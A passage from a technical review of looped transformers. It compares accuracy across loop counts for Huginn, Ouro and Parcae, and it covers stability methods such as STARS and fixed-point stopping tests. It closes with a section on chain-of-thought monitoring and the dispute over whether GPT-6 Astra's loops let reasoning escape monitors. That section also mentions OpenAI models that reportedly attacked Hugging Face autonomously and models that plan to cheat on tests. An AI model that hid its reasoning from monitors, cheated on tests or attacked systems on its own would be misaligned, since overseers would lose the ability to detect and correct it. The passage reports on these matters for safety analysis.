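| 8 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 |

The jump on HellaSwag between 16 and 32 loops is probably a measurement error. Geiping and colleagues write that HellaSwag needs only eight loops to come close to its peak, which the table contradicts. When Apple researchers repeated the measurement for *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Huginn scored 66.3 with 16 loops and 66.7 with 32. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 37.6 with both 16 and 32 loops.

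On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 26.7% at eight loops, 38.2% at 16, 39.1% at 32 and 39.7% at 64. The gain from 32 to 64 loops is about eight questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. Generation speed fell from 78.6 tokens per second at eight loops to 11.1 at 64.

Accuracy levels off after more loops when the prompt is longer. Geiping and colleagues put solved examples before each ARC-Challenge question. Without examples, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops. With one example, it stopped rising after about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples, after about 32. This suggests that later loops are useful when the prompt contains more information.

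Stopping Huginn after one loop gives an unfair baseline for judging the gain from looping. Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model that passes through the block only once, and compared the two after 180 billion tokens of training.

| After 180 billion tokens | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, stopped after 1 loop | 29.2 | 0.0 |
| Twin trained with 1 pass | 37.3 | 1.8 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 48.8 | 9.0 |

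On HellaSwag, about two fifths of the apparent gain disappears with the fair baseline. On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain remains, and the looped model solves five times as many problems as the twin. The looped model also used far more computation per token in training.

### Ouro loses accuracy beyond four loops

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro with eight loops for the first 3 trillion tokens. The loss spiked, so they used four loops for the remaining 4.7 trillion. They then tested the 1.4-billion-parameter model with one to eight loops. The last column is for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

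| Loops | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 54.9 | 71.2 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 60.9 | 74.3 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 73.7 | 66.6 |
| 6 | 59.7 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 64.5 |

The second loop adds 16 to 19 points of accuracy and the fourth adds at most 1.5. Running four more loops then lowers it by about three points on each test.

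Accuracy can fall much more when the model writes out its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of Ouro, called Thinking, on worked solutions. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 2.6-billion-parameter Thinking model scored 76.4% with four loops, 71.9% with five, 57.6% with seven and 39.3% with eight. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score was highest with three loops (70.3%) and fell to 39.0% with eight.

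One likely reason is that errors compound. A multiple-choice test scores a single decision, but a written solution involves hundreds or thousands, each of which becomes input to the next. If too many loops made one crucial token in a thousand wrong, a solution with 500 crucial tokens would have no such errors only 61% of the time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Thinking model lost only about five points on OlympiadBench between four loops and eight.

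Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's responses to harmful requests became safer with every increase in loops, including increases beyond the four used in training.

### Comparing at the same multiple

Huginn trained with about eight times as many loops as Ouro, so comparing the two at the same loop count would be misleading. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) shows how large this effect can be by comparing three small networks that each apply 24 layers in training, as four loops of six layers, two loops of twelve, or one pass through 24. After 32 loops, which is 8, 16 and 32 times their respective training counts, their accuracies were 0.907, 0.838 and 0.490. When each network ran for eight times its own training count, the accuracies were 0.907, 0.918 and 0.828, and the remaining differences were within the variation between training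 runs.

The next table therefore compares each language model at its training count and at twice that count.

| Model and test | Loops in training | Score at that count | Score at twice that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, GSM8K | 32 on average | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Ouro 2.6B, HellaSwag | 4 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 4 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 4 | 76.4 | 39.3 |

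As the number of loops grows, Huginn's accuracy levels off without dropping, while Ouro's ranges from leveling off to collapsing, depending on the test. Huginn had an advantage because its training used random loop counts that sometimes went well above 32.

Accuracy can also plateau within the range of loop counts used in training. *dLoop* (2026) describes a looped diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. The model was trained with zero to three extra loops. Its GSM8K score peaked at 79.2% with two extra loops and fell to 78.2% with three. With four and five, both outside the training range, it scored 78.1% and 78.4%.

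None of these language models clearly kept improving past its training range. The clear examples of such improvement come from puzzles, such as the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues and InfiLoop's small late gains on sudoku. A larger maze needs more loops because its path is longer, while a GSM8K question stays the same size however long the model runs.

### Parcae's curve has a floor

Prairie and colleagues measured the plateau precisely enough to fit an equation to it. They trained versions of Parcae with 140 million and 370 million parameters, with average loop counts from 2 to 12, and ran each for up to 24 loops. The test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, followed

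L(T) = L∞ + Z · e^(−zT)

where T is the number of loops the model runs, and L∞, Z and z are constants fitted to each model. Each loop removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the floor L∞. In a 140-million-parameter model trained with eight loops on average, the loss was 3.28 after one loop, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight. Its combined benchmark score rose from 7.5 to 13.5 and then to 14.0.

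The fitted rate z turned out to be inversely proportional to μ, the average number of loops in training. Prairie and colleagues could therefore write one law for all the models:

L(T) = floor(μ, D) + Z · e^(−zT/μ)

where D is the number of training tokens and Z and z are now the same for every model. The second term depends only on the ratio T/μ. A model trained with 12 loops needs 12 to close as much of its gap as a model trained with four closes in four. The floor does not depend on T at all, so running more loops can never get below it. On models that Prairie and colleagues had left out of the fit, the law's predictions were off by about 1% on average.

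If a looped transformer's state is nearing a fixed point, we would expect the gap between its loss and a floor to shrink by a constant fraction with each loop. But training with more loops lowers that floor, so even if a trained model appears only to settle, the loss it settles to depends on how many loops it was trained with.

Saunshi and colleagues varied the loops in training directly. They trained a separate model for each setting, looping a four-layer block 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 times, and found that accuracy followed

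accuracy = α · log(depth) + β

where depth is the total number of layers the model runs. Every doubling of the depth adds the same number of points, and the curve has no floor or ceiling in the range they tested. On a group of basic reasoning tests, accuracy rose 1.19 times as fast when depth came from loops as when it came from new layers.

On general text, adding new layers helps more than repeating existing ones. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted a scaling law in which a block looped r times counts as r^0.46 separate blocks, so four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks and eight loops about 2.6. In their example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. These figures are consistent if the loop contains about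 190 million of the 410 million parameters, since 220 + 1.9 × 190 is about 580 and 220 + 4 × 190 is 980.

When the number of parameters is fixed, loops can still be a better use of computation than more training data. Prairie and colleagues compared the two at 140 million parameters. With a small training budget (2 × 10^18 operations), the model without loops had the higher benchmark score, 10.5 against 9.0. With 32 times that budget, a model with ten loops scored higher, 16.2 against 15.0.

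### Penalizing the spectral radius

Yang and colleagues set out to stop the collapse in Ouro. They first studied it in one-layer loops trained to add four-digit numbers with four loops. When the state could grow freely, accuracy held for a while past four loops, then collapsed as the state drifted away. When outer normalization kept the state bounded, the state settled where the answers were wrong. Adding layers before and after the loop made almost no difference to either problem. Penalizing the step change hardly helped accuracy, but training with random loop counts helped a lot.

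Their method, STARS, combines random loop counts with a penalty on the loop's Jacobian J. The training objective is

(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · |Jv|²

where v is a direction in the space of states, |Jv| is how much one loop stretches a small disturbance in that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea comes from power iteration, a standard way to estimate a spectral radius without writing out the matrix. Multiplying a random direction by J many times usually turns it towards the direction that grows most in the long run, and the stretch per step then approaches the spectral radius.

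Yang and colleagues use a single step because more steps made training unstable and computationally demanding. They apply the penalty to the state reached after a random number of loops, since finding the true fixed point would take too much computation. As their algorithm is written, one step from a random direction measures the average stretch, not the largest. The average of |Jv|² over random directions is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun penalized in their equilibrium models in 2021. Yang and colleagues consider that older penalty too restrictive, but their own may be close to it in practice.

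On addition, the model trained with STARS kept 100% accuracy at every loop count tested. In a harder test, Ouro 1.4B was fine-tuned on 400,000 math problems. The table gives the average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

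STARS raised the best score by 3.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning and cut the drop in accuracy between four loops and eight from 17.5 points to 8.6. Accuracy still did not level off, and the model did worse with eight loops than with two. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy does not always rise with more loops.

Training with STARS took about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, with random loop counts and the penalty each accounting for about half of the increase. The penalty also needs careful tuning. The addition model learned its task with λ = 0.1 but struggled at 0.15 and 0.20, which fits the tradeoff that a stronger pull towards a fixed point limits what a loop can express.

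### Changing one number

With more loops, Huginn settles and keeps its accuracy, while Ouro drifts and loses accuracy. This suggests that settling protects accuracy, but other differences between the models could also explain the result. Ouro was trained on almost ten times as much text, has no input injection, and was trained on predictions after every loop.

Blayney and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on the 140-million-parameter Parcae. They used a single number, ρ, in place of the part of the loop that carries the old state forward, which makes ρ the spectral radius of the linear part. They trained versions with ρ set at values from 0.25 to 1.0 and kept the rest of the recipe as similar as possible. Each version trained with eight loops on average and never more than 16. They then ran the models for up to 128 loops, so every loop after the sixteenth was beyond the training range.

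At ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model passed its training range. The stable versions kept the same state size and perplexity out to 128 loops. Because the versions differ in only one setting, the difference must come from ρ or from chance in training, whereas a gap between Huginn and Ouro could have many causes.

At ρ = 1.0, the coda might fail because the linear part of the state grows with every loop. The coda was trained on states with up to 16 copies of the injected input, but after 128 loops it receives 128 copies. At ρ = 0.25, the total levels off at about 1.33 copies.

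The experiment used a small model and measured perplexity, not accuracy on reasoning problems. Also, ρ controls only the linear part of the loop. Stability prevented the collapse, but performance still plateaued as loops were added. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps reasoning or restricts it.

### What half the loops are worth

If most of the gain comes early, a model might do as well with fewer loops. The Apple researchers behind *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* tested this with a method called LoopCD, which uses the prediction after the first loop as a reference. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and LoopCD changes each logit to

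new logit = last + ω · (last − first)

where "last" and "first" are the token's logits after the last and first loops and ω sets the strength. Suppose token A has a logit of 2.0 after both loops, while token B rises from 1.0 to 1.9. The model would normally choose A. With ω = 0.5, B's logit becomes 2.35 and the model chooses B, because the loops were moving towards it. A second version does the same with the latent states before the coda. Neither version needs any training.

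At full depth, LoopCD raised the average score in all four model families tested. The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro Thinking model improved from 61.9% to 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, and Huginn rose from 22.6% to 31.7% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

The researchers then halved the number of loops in Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of the language model Qwen3. With LoopCD, the halved models matched or beat the full-depth models without LoopCD on average across seven multiple-choice tests, and they used 22.5% to 48.2% less arithmetic. Most of that saving is possible without LoopCD, because halving the loops alone lowered scores by only 0.17 to 1.29 points. When both versions use LoopCD, the full-depth models still score slightly higher. Huginn, for example, averaged 62.2 with 32 loops and 61.8 with 16.

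The later loops still change answers. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn's answer after the first loop differed from its final answer on 51% of the questions, and its answer after the sixteenth loop differed on 7%. Accuracy was the same with 16 loops as with 32, so the later loops must have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

The success of LoopCD also shows that the state Huginn settles into is not the best input for its coda. Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, describe a separate method with the same name and nearly the same idea, which raised Huginn's GSM8K score from 33.2% to 36.6%. Doubling the loops from 32 to 64 gained only 0.6 points in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*. Once the state has settled, more loops cannot move it further in the direction it was going, but contrasting it with an early loop can.

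Later loops seem to help mainly on a minority of tokens. Yu and colleagues found that on 10% to 15% of the tokens Huginn generates, the model becomes confident early, then loses confidence and tries to revise its choice. Many of these "hard" tokens are numbers, operators or words that open a new reasoning step. Replacing hard tokens at random turned 53% of correct GSM8K solutions into wrong ones, compared with 31% for other tokens. On the remaining tokens, the model's preference grows stronger from loop to loop. Stopping as soon as the state barely changed doubled generation speed without lowering GSM8K accuracy (33.7% against 33.2%).

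Zhu and colleagues did something similar in Ouro by training a small exit gate to stop when another loop would hardly improve the prediction. Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.4% when it always ran four.

Training can move some of what the later loops do into the first. In *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), models wrote solutions with all their loops and then trained to produce the same text after a single loop, which raised their accuracy at every loop count. The later loops still helped after this training. A model with four loops on average scored 48.5% on GSM8K with one loop, 59.1% with two and 62.7% with four.

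### Loops against written reasoning

Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn could do as well on GSM8K by running more loops as by writing out its reasoning. When told to answer without written reasoning, it never came close to its score with written reasoning, however many loops they ran. They give that score as 24.9% under strict answer matching and 38.1% under lenient matching. Geiping and colleagues list the same two figures for a prompt without worked examples. With eight worked examples of written reasoning in the prompt, Huginn scored 34.8% and 42.1%, so the advantage of written reasoning over extra loops is probably larger than Lu and colleagues suggest.

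Writing out reasoning steps does not replace the loops either. With a single loop, Huginn solved no GSM8K problems even when it could write out its steps. The Ouro Thinking models of Zhu and colleagues also write long solutions, but their OlympiadBench scores still depend heavily on the first few loops.

| Loops | Ouro 1.4B Thinking | Ouro 2.6B Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
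| 3 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 76.4 |

A single loop may do so badly partly because these models learned to write solutions with four.

None of these experiments holds the total computation fixed. If Huginn writes a 200-token solution with 32 loops per token, it runs its block 6,400 times. It could instead run all 6,400 loops on a single answer token, but its accuracy on GSM8K is almost flat from 16 loops onwards, so nearly all of them would probably add little. Each written token gives the block a new input, whereas further loops on the same token only bring the state closer to where it was already going.

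## Tests of whether extra loops did any work

Benchmark curves show what extra loops add on average, but people who run a looped model often want to know whether the loops contributed to a particular answer and whether the model had finished computing it. They rarely have an answer key, so developers check whether the model's state or output has stopped changing, or whether runs from different starting states agree.

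### Stopping when the state settles

Movahedi and colleagues built the step-change test into their Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), from June 2026. The model has 7 million parameters and repeats a block of two transformer layers until another loop hardly changes the state.

Each layer has two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward network, and each sub-layer adds its output to the state. Most looped models use post-norm, which rescales the state after every addition. This keeps the state bounded, but in a test where longer problems need more depth, post-norm models gained little from training with more loops. Pre-norm rescales only the copy of the state that a sub-layer reads. It trains better in very deep networks, but nothing stops the state from growing, and the plain pre-norm model diverged. FPRM uses pre-norm and bounds the state by residual scaling instead:

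z ← α₁z + β₁g(norm(z)) in each sub-layer g

z ← α₂z + β₂x between loops

The two α values are learned and lie between 0 and 1. With four sub-layers, they determine the β values through β₂ = 1 − α₂α₁⁴ and β₁ = β₂(1 − α₁)/(1 − α₁⁴). Training starts from α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = 0.25, so only 0.25 × 0.75⁴, or about 8%, of the old state passes straight through a loop. If no sub-layer can output a vector longer than c, the state's long-run length cannot exceed α₂c plus the length of x.

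A bounded state can still circle, so FPRM also damps its updates, moving only a fraction η of the way to the new state. It reduces η only when progress stalls. In the sudoku tests, it multiplied η by 0.997 whenever ten loops passed without a new minimum of the residual

r = max |f(z, x) − z| / max |f(z, x)|

where each maximum runs over all the numbers in the state. FPRM stops when r falls below 0.1. Since r compares z with the undamped f(z, x), heavy damping cannot make it look small.

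FPRM also stops after 35,000 loops, or when η becomes tiny, whether or not the state has settled, so a log of the run should record which condition ended it. A tolerance of 0.1 is loose, since a slowly contracting loop can take small steps while still far from its fixed point. Movahedi and colleagues found that the exact tolerance made little difference, perhaps because the answer settles well before the state does.

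*Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (2026) describes a similar stopping rule inside a single attention layer. In training, its method computes gradients only for the entries that met the rule, which is sensible because the equilibrium formula assumes a fixed point.

The next table compares FPRM with a Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) of the same size. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, and both allow two guesses per puzzle.

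| Benchmark | FPRM | TRM, as published | TRM, as Movahedi and colleagues reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 94.2% | 74.7% | 72.6% |
| Maze-Hard | 87.0% | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 47.5% | 44.6% | 40.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 6.2% | 7.8% | 6.2% |

The sudoku figure appears to come from the best run. Across three training runs with a faster damping schedule, FPRM averaged 80.6% on sudoku, with a range from 75.1% to 85.0%, while TRM averaged 66.9%. On mazes, the two averages differed by one percentage point. Residual scaling seems to matter more than where the normalization is placed. With both scaling parameters, pre-norm averaged 86.2% and post-norm 85.0%, a difference within the spread between runs.

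FPRM used more loops on sudokus with more empty cells. This is weak evidence of extra reasoning, because Kim's compute law shows that loop counts can also rise when a problem is merely close to a threshold. The state-tracking test is more convincing. FPRM had to compose a list of rearrangements of five objects, one after another. After training on lists of up to 32, it solved 98.1% of lists of 128, using 120 loops on average, or about one per item. Difficulty in this test is the number of dependent steps, and the loop count tracked that number.

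On the hardest sudokus, FPRM had not halted after 10,000 layers, and Movahedi and colleagues left these puzzles out of one of their comparisons. Puzzles that halt early still wait for the last one in their batch to finish, so early halting reduces the loop count but not yet the running time.

### Stopping when the output settles

Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, took FPRM's block and changed the stopping rule. Their model, published in September, chooses actions in puzzle games and simulated robot tasks. After each loop it produces a probability for every action, and it stops when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the last two distributions falls below 0.001. For distributions p and q, this is

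KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a))

summed over the actions a. It is zero when the distributions are identical. A shift from 50–50 to 52–48 between two actions gives 0.0008, so the loop would stop there, even if each further loop would have moved the odds another two points the same way.

The main test was Boxoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets in which one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Rusch and colleagues compared their adaptive model, which can stop looping early, with versions trained with a fixed 4, 8 or 16 loops. The 4-loop and 8-loop versions did substantially worse than the adaptive model, while the 16-loop version matched it. The adaptive model stopped before 16 loops in more than 95% of cases and ran over 60% faster than the 16-loop version.

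Loop counts rose from about six to more than ten as the number of remaining pushes went from 1 to 19, but only in games the model went on to win. In lost games, the count had no clear relation to difficulty. An observer therefore cannot tell from a high loop count, before the game ends, whether the model is working through a hard position or is lost.

The loops changed what the state contained. A probe of the state predicted the next optimal push correctly 50% of the time after one loop and 75% after sixteen. Its accuracy for the push sixteen moves ahead rose only from 27% to 30%.

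The two stopping rules can disagree in two cases. If the state keeps circling without changing the output, Looped Actor's rule stops, while FPRM's rule continues or damps the circling. The output can also stay the same while the state moves towards a different answer. For example, a rule that waits for ten unchanged signs would stop the loop tanh(2z + 0.6) too early, because from −1 it turns positive only on the twelfth pass.

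Geiping and colleagues applied the same type of early-exit rule to each token in Huginn, with a KL threshold of 0.0005. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) compared such signals on multiple-choice questions with Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model. Pagadala chose the thresholds on development data, allowing at most one point of accuracy loss. A probe trained to predict whether the answer would change again saved almost exactly as many loops as the plain KL rule, with a difference of 0.1% of the four-loop budget and an interval that included zero. On Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations that was not used to choose the thresholds, the probe lost 3.26 points of accuracy, so a stopping signal that is safe on one kind of question may not be safe on another.

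Pagadala also found that Ouro's released code saves no computation when its exit gate fires. The code runs all four loops and then picks which loop's output to use for each token. A model's exit loop may therefore differ from the number of loops it ran.

### Signals that mislead

Blayney and colleagues saw cosine similarity falsely indicate convergence when a state grew without limit. A two-dimensional example reproduces this. If the state starts at (0, 1) and every loop adds (1, 0), the state after t loops is (t, 1). The cosine similarity between the states after loops 10 and 11 is 0.99996, although each step is as long as the first.

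Dividing the step by the size of the state does not solve the problem. FPRM's residual for this loop is 1/11 after ten loops, which is below 0.1, so its rule would accept a loop that never settles. FPRM itself is protected because residual scaling keeps its state from growing in this way. Tests of a model without such a bound have to report the absolute step and the length of the state alongside any relative measure.

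*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* describes a small language model that ran each block exactly twice in training. The table shows what happened with more passes. Direction change is one minus the cosine similarity, and a lower loss is better.

| Passes | Direction change | Relative step | KL between successive outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.229 | 0.085 | 2.92 |
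| 3 | 0.009 | 0.172 | 0.038 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.150 | 0.028 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.124 | 0.017 | 3.75 |

All three signals shrink while the predictions get worse. A rule based on direction would indicate convergence and stop the loop after four or five passes. A rule based on the relative step might never stop it, because the state grows by about 9% per pass.

The paper concludes that stopping rules should be based on the output, but the KL values aren't enough to decide when to stop either. A sister model, trained with two to four passes, had almost the same KL at five passes (0.018), and its loss there was within 0.01 of its best. These KL values average over readouts from all six blocks, so the final output alone might separate the two models better. Sampling the number of passes in training seems to make a settled state a usable sign of a good output.

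A state can also stop changing completely at a wrong answer, as happened in Helbling and colleagues' looped sudoku models before they changed the training.

### Looking before the state settles

Some researchers skip a late loop and check whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that this test is uninformative once the state has reached a fixed point, because skipping a loop there changes nothing and neighboring loops look identical, whatever the model did earlier. They call this problem tail blindness. A model that does useful computation for ten loops and then stays at a fixed point for twenty gets the same results on late-loop tests as one that needed only one loop.

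In one experiment, 64 small looped transformers all solved their training task, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models that solved enough longer inputs to test, skipping one loop never made a model fail an example it had solved.

Their alternative is convergence time, the first loop after which the decoded answer at a position never changes again. If it stays flat as the input length n grows, the model has found a shortcut or is only refining an early answer. Growth with log n suggests that the model combines the input pairwise, and growth with n suggests that it works one step at a time. As a control, they trained a model that could see the i-th token only from loop i onwards, which forces it to work in order. Its convergence time rose by exactly one loop per token. They also replaced the state at single positions and loops, and the damage spread only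 to later positions, at the speed expected from the convergence times.

When the correct answers are known, measuring accuracy after each added loop gives the same information. One of their models composed rearrangements of five objects and had to output the running result at each of 32 positions.

| Loops | Positions correct | Positions finished at one per loop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26% | 25% |
| 16 | 51% | 50% |
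| 24 | 78% | 75% |
| 32 | 99% | 100% |

This is very clear evidence that the extra loops did work. Accuracy can still fall if the model keeps looping after the work is complete. On a smaller group, a model trained with about eight loops at this length got 69% of positions right after 8 loops, 97% after 16 and 78% after 48. Zhang and colleagues did not apply their measure to language models, where the number of steps a question needs is usually unknown.

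Zhang and colleagues trained three sets of 16 models, varying only the random seed within each set, and tried to predict each model's accuracy on longer inputs from its behavior on inputs of the training length. Whether the model had finished its computation within its loops gave rank correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58. Restart agreement, measured by the path-independence score, gave 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21, a worse result than in the experiments of Anil and colleagues. The restart test can't be used on some models. Ouro, for example, receives its prompt only through the starting state, so changing that state also changes the question.

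### One more loop

Checking whether a loop has reached a fixed point takes little compute. Suppose a model took 64 loops to reach a state z. Anyone who has the weights, the input x and z can run one more loop and compare f(z, x) with z. If the two match, the state has stopped changing, and the check took one loop instead of 64. FPRM's residual is this comparison, made at every loop. For a language model, the checker also needs the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, and a small tolerance, because rounding differs between machines.

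If one more loop leaves the state unchanged, the state is a fixed point, but this doesn't show how the model got there or whether nearby states converge to it. For the loop 0.5z + 3, the state 6 passes this check whether the model reached it after 64 loops, started there because of a good first guess, or looked the number up. The state 6 also passes for the loop 2z − 6, which pushes nearby states away from 6. Running the loop again from a slightly altered state distinguishes the two loops, since 0.5z + 3 takes 6.1 to 6.05 and 2z − 6 takes it to 6.2. When the state has thousands of numbers, one such alteration tests only one direction.

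The fixed-point check tests whether one more loop leaves the state unchanged. A state that cycles between values fails the check even if the model has finished its work. For example, the loop 12 − z turns 4 into 8 and then 8 back into 4, so the state changes on every pass. A wrong sudoku grid that has stopped changing passes as easily as the correct one. Passing the check can therefore confirm that the state has settled, but it is not evidence that the answer is correct or that 64 loops ran.

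Most published methods for certifying equilibrium models certify robustness, meaning that no small change to the input can change the output. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) covers monotone models, which are designed to meet the conditions for solving the fixed-point equation, and argues that their small size makes them easier to certify than ordinary deep networks. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) represents the fixed point symbolically, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the loops. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) uses random smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the vote.

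Convergence alone does not guarantee robustness. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that researchers expected equilibrium models to resist small input changes because their fixed points are attractors, but that experiments showed otherwise. An attractor corrects a disturbance to the state, but a change in the input moves the attractor. A certificate of robustness also doesn't show whether the answer is correct or how many loops the model used.

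### Reading the signals together

The table below combines the three signals that need no answer key. "At rest" means another loop changes the state by no more than a small tolerance, measured without the cosine error. "Restarts agree" means runs from different starting states give the same answer after the same number of loops. In every row, the answer may be right or wrong.

| State | Answer | Restarts | What the combination supports |
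|---|---|---|---|
| at rest | stable | agree | The loop has finished, and the start probably does not matter. More loops or starts are unlikely to help. |
| at rest | stable | disagree | The input has several attractors. More starts may help, but longer runs will not. |
| at rest | changing | agree | The state is not really at rest, or the answer hangs on a tiny difference. Tighten the tolerance and run on. |
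| at rest | changing | disagree | The same, and the runs are too short to show whether there are several attractors. |
| moving | stable | agree | The remaining motion may be irrelevant to the answer, or every run may be in a slow bottleneck. A much longer run on similar problems can tell. |
| moving | stable | disagree | Each run is near a different answer and may yet leave it. Run longer before comparing. |
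| moving | changing | agree | All runs follow much the same path. The loop may still be computing, may be cycling through answers, or may be losing a correct one. |
| moving | changing | disagree | The loop has not finished. If this persists far beyond the training depth, it is probably unstable. |

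## Monitoring a deployed looped model: GPT-6 Astra

The tests in the last section require a model's latent states, and most also require its weights. Commercial developers keep both private for their strongest models. Even inside those companies, people who want to know why a model did something rely heavily on the text it wrote while reasoning. In September 2026, a report that OpenAI had built loops into its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, started a dispute about how much of the model's reasoning could happen in the loops without appearing in that text.

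### What a monitor can read

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the reasoning that the first model writes before answering or acting, and flags signs of trouble such as a plan to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a unique but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They concede that some misbehavior gets past the monitor and ask developers to consider how design decisions affect what it can see. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contributed to the paper.

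The method works because models need the text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning between one written token and the next, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back in. The limit depends on the model's serial depth. If a problem takes 1,000 dependent steps and the model can do 100 between tokens, at least nine intermediate results have to pass through the text. If it can do 200, the minimum falls to four. A 150-step problem goes from needing one written result to needing none.

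Loops add depth, so they reduce the amount of reasoning a model must write down. How much it writes beyond that minimum depends on its training.

Critics had a recent reason to care about monitoring. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, and reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026) in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

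### What OpenAI has disclosed about the design

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development, The Information attributed part of the model's performance to recurrent depth and warned that the model would reveal less of its thinking as a result. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) reproduces parts of the article. According to these extracts, the limitation was not necessarily a significant issue in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers might take the technique further.

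Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI pointed back to the post when asked for details. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

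OpenAI does not appear to have published details of Astra's architecture by early December. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes the training data and reasoning training in general terms but does not give the number of layers or loops. On 9 September, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treated the looped architecture as a rumor. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

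Pachocki's factor of two limits Astra's depth, but we can't tell from it which kind of loop Astra has. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth either, so the limit itself is uncertain. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers, so that Astra could have up to 200. A model with 20 ordinary layers could reach 200 by running a block of 60 layers three times or a block of four layers 45 times. These would be very different models. Ouro, which runs a large block four times, never settles, while Huginn, which runs a small one about 32 times, settles within a few loops.

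Pachocki's post, if accurate, rules out the most extreme fears. One researcher, xuan, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, compared limited looping to stacking more layers and said that only something like 100 full passes before each token would change that view. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, first called the news "very bad if true", but after the post he described it as a minor increase in opaque serial depth, the serial depth that never passes through readable text.

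### Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in what it calls non-adversarial conditions, in which nobody tries to make the model evade the monitor. The tests come mostly from a suite that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, partly released in April. A model performs a task, and a monitor (here GPT-5.6 Sol itself) answers a question about what the model did. There are three kinds of question:

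- Intervention: if the testers slip a hint into the task, did the hint influence the answer?
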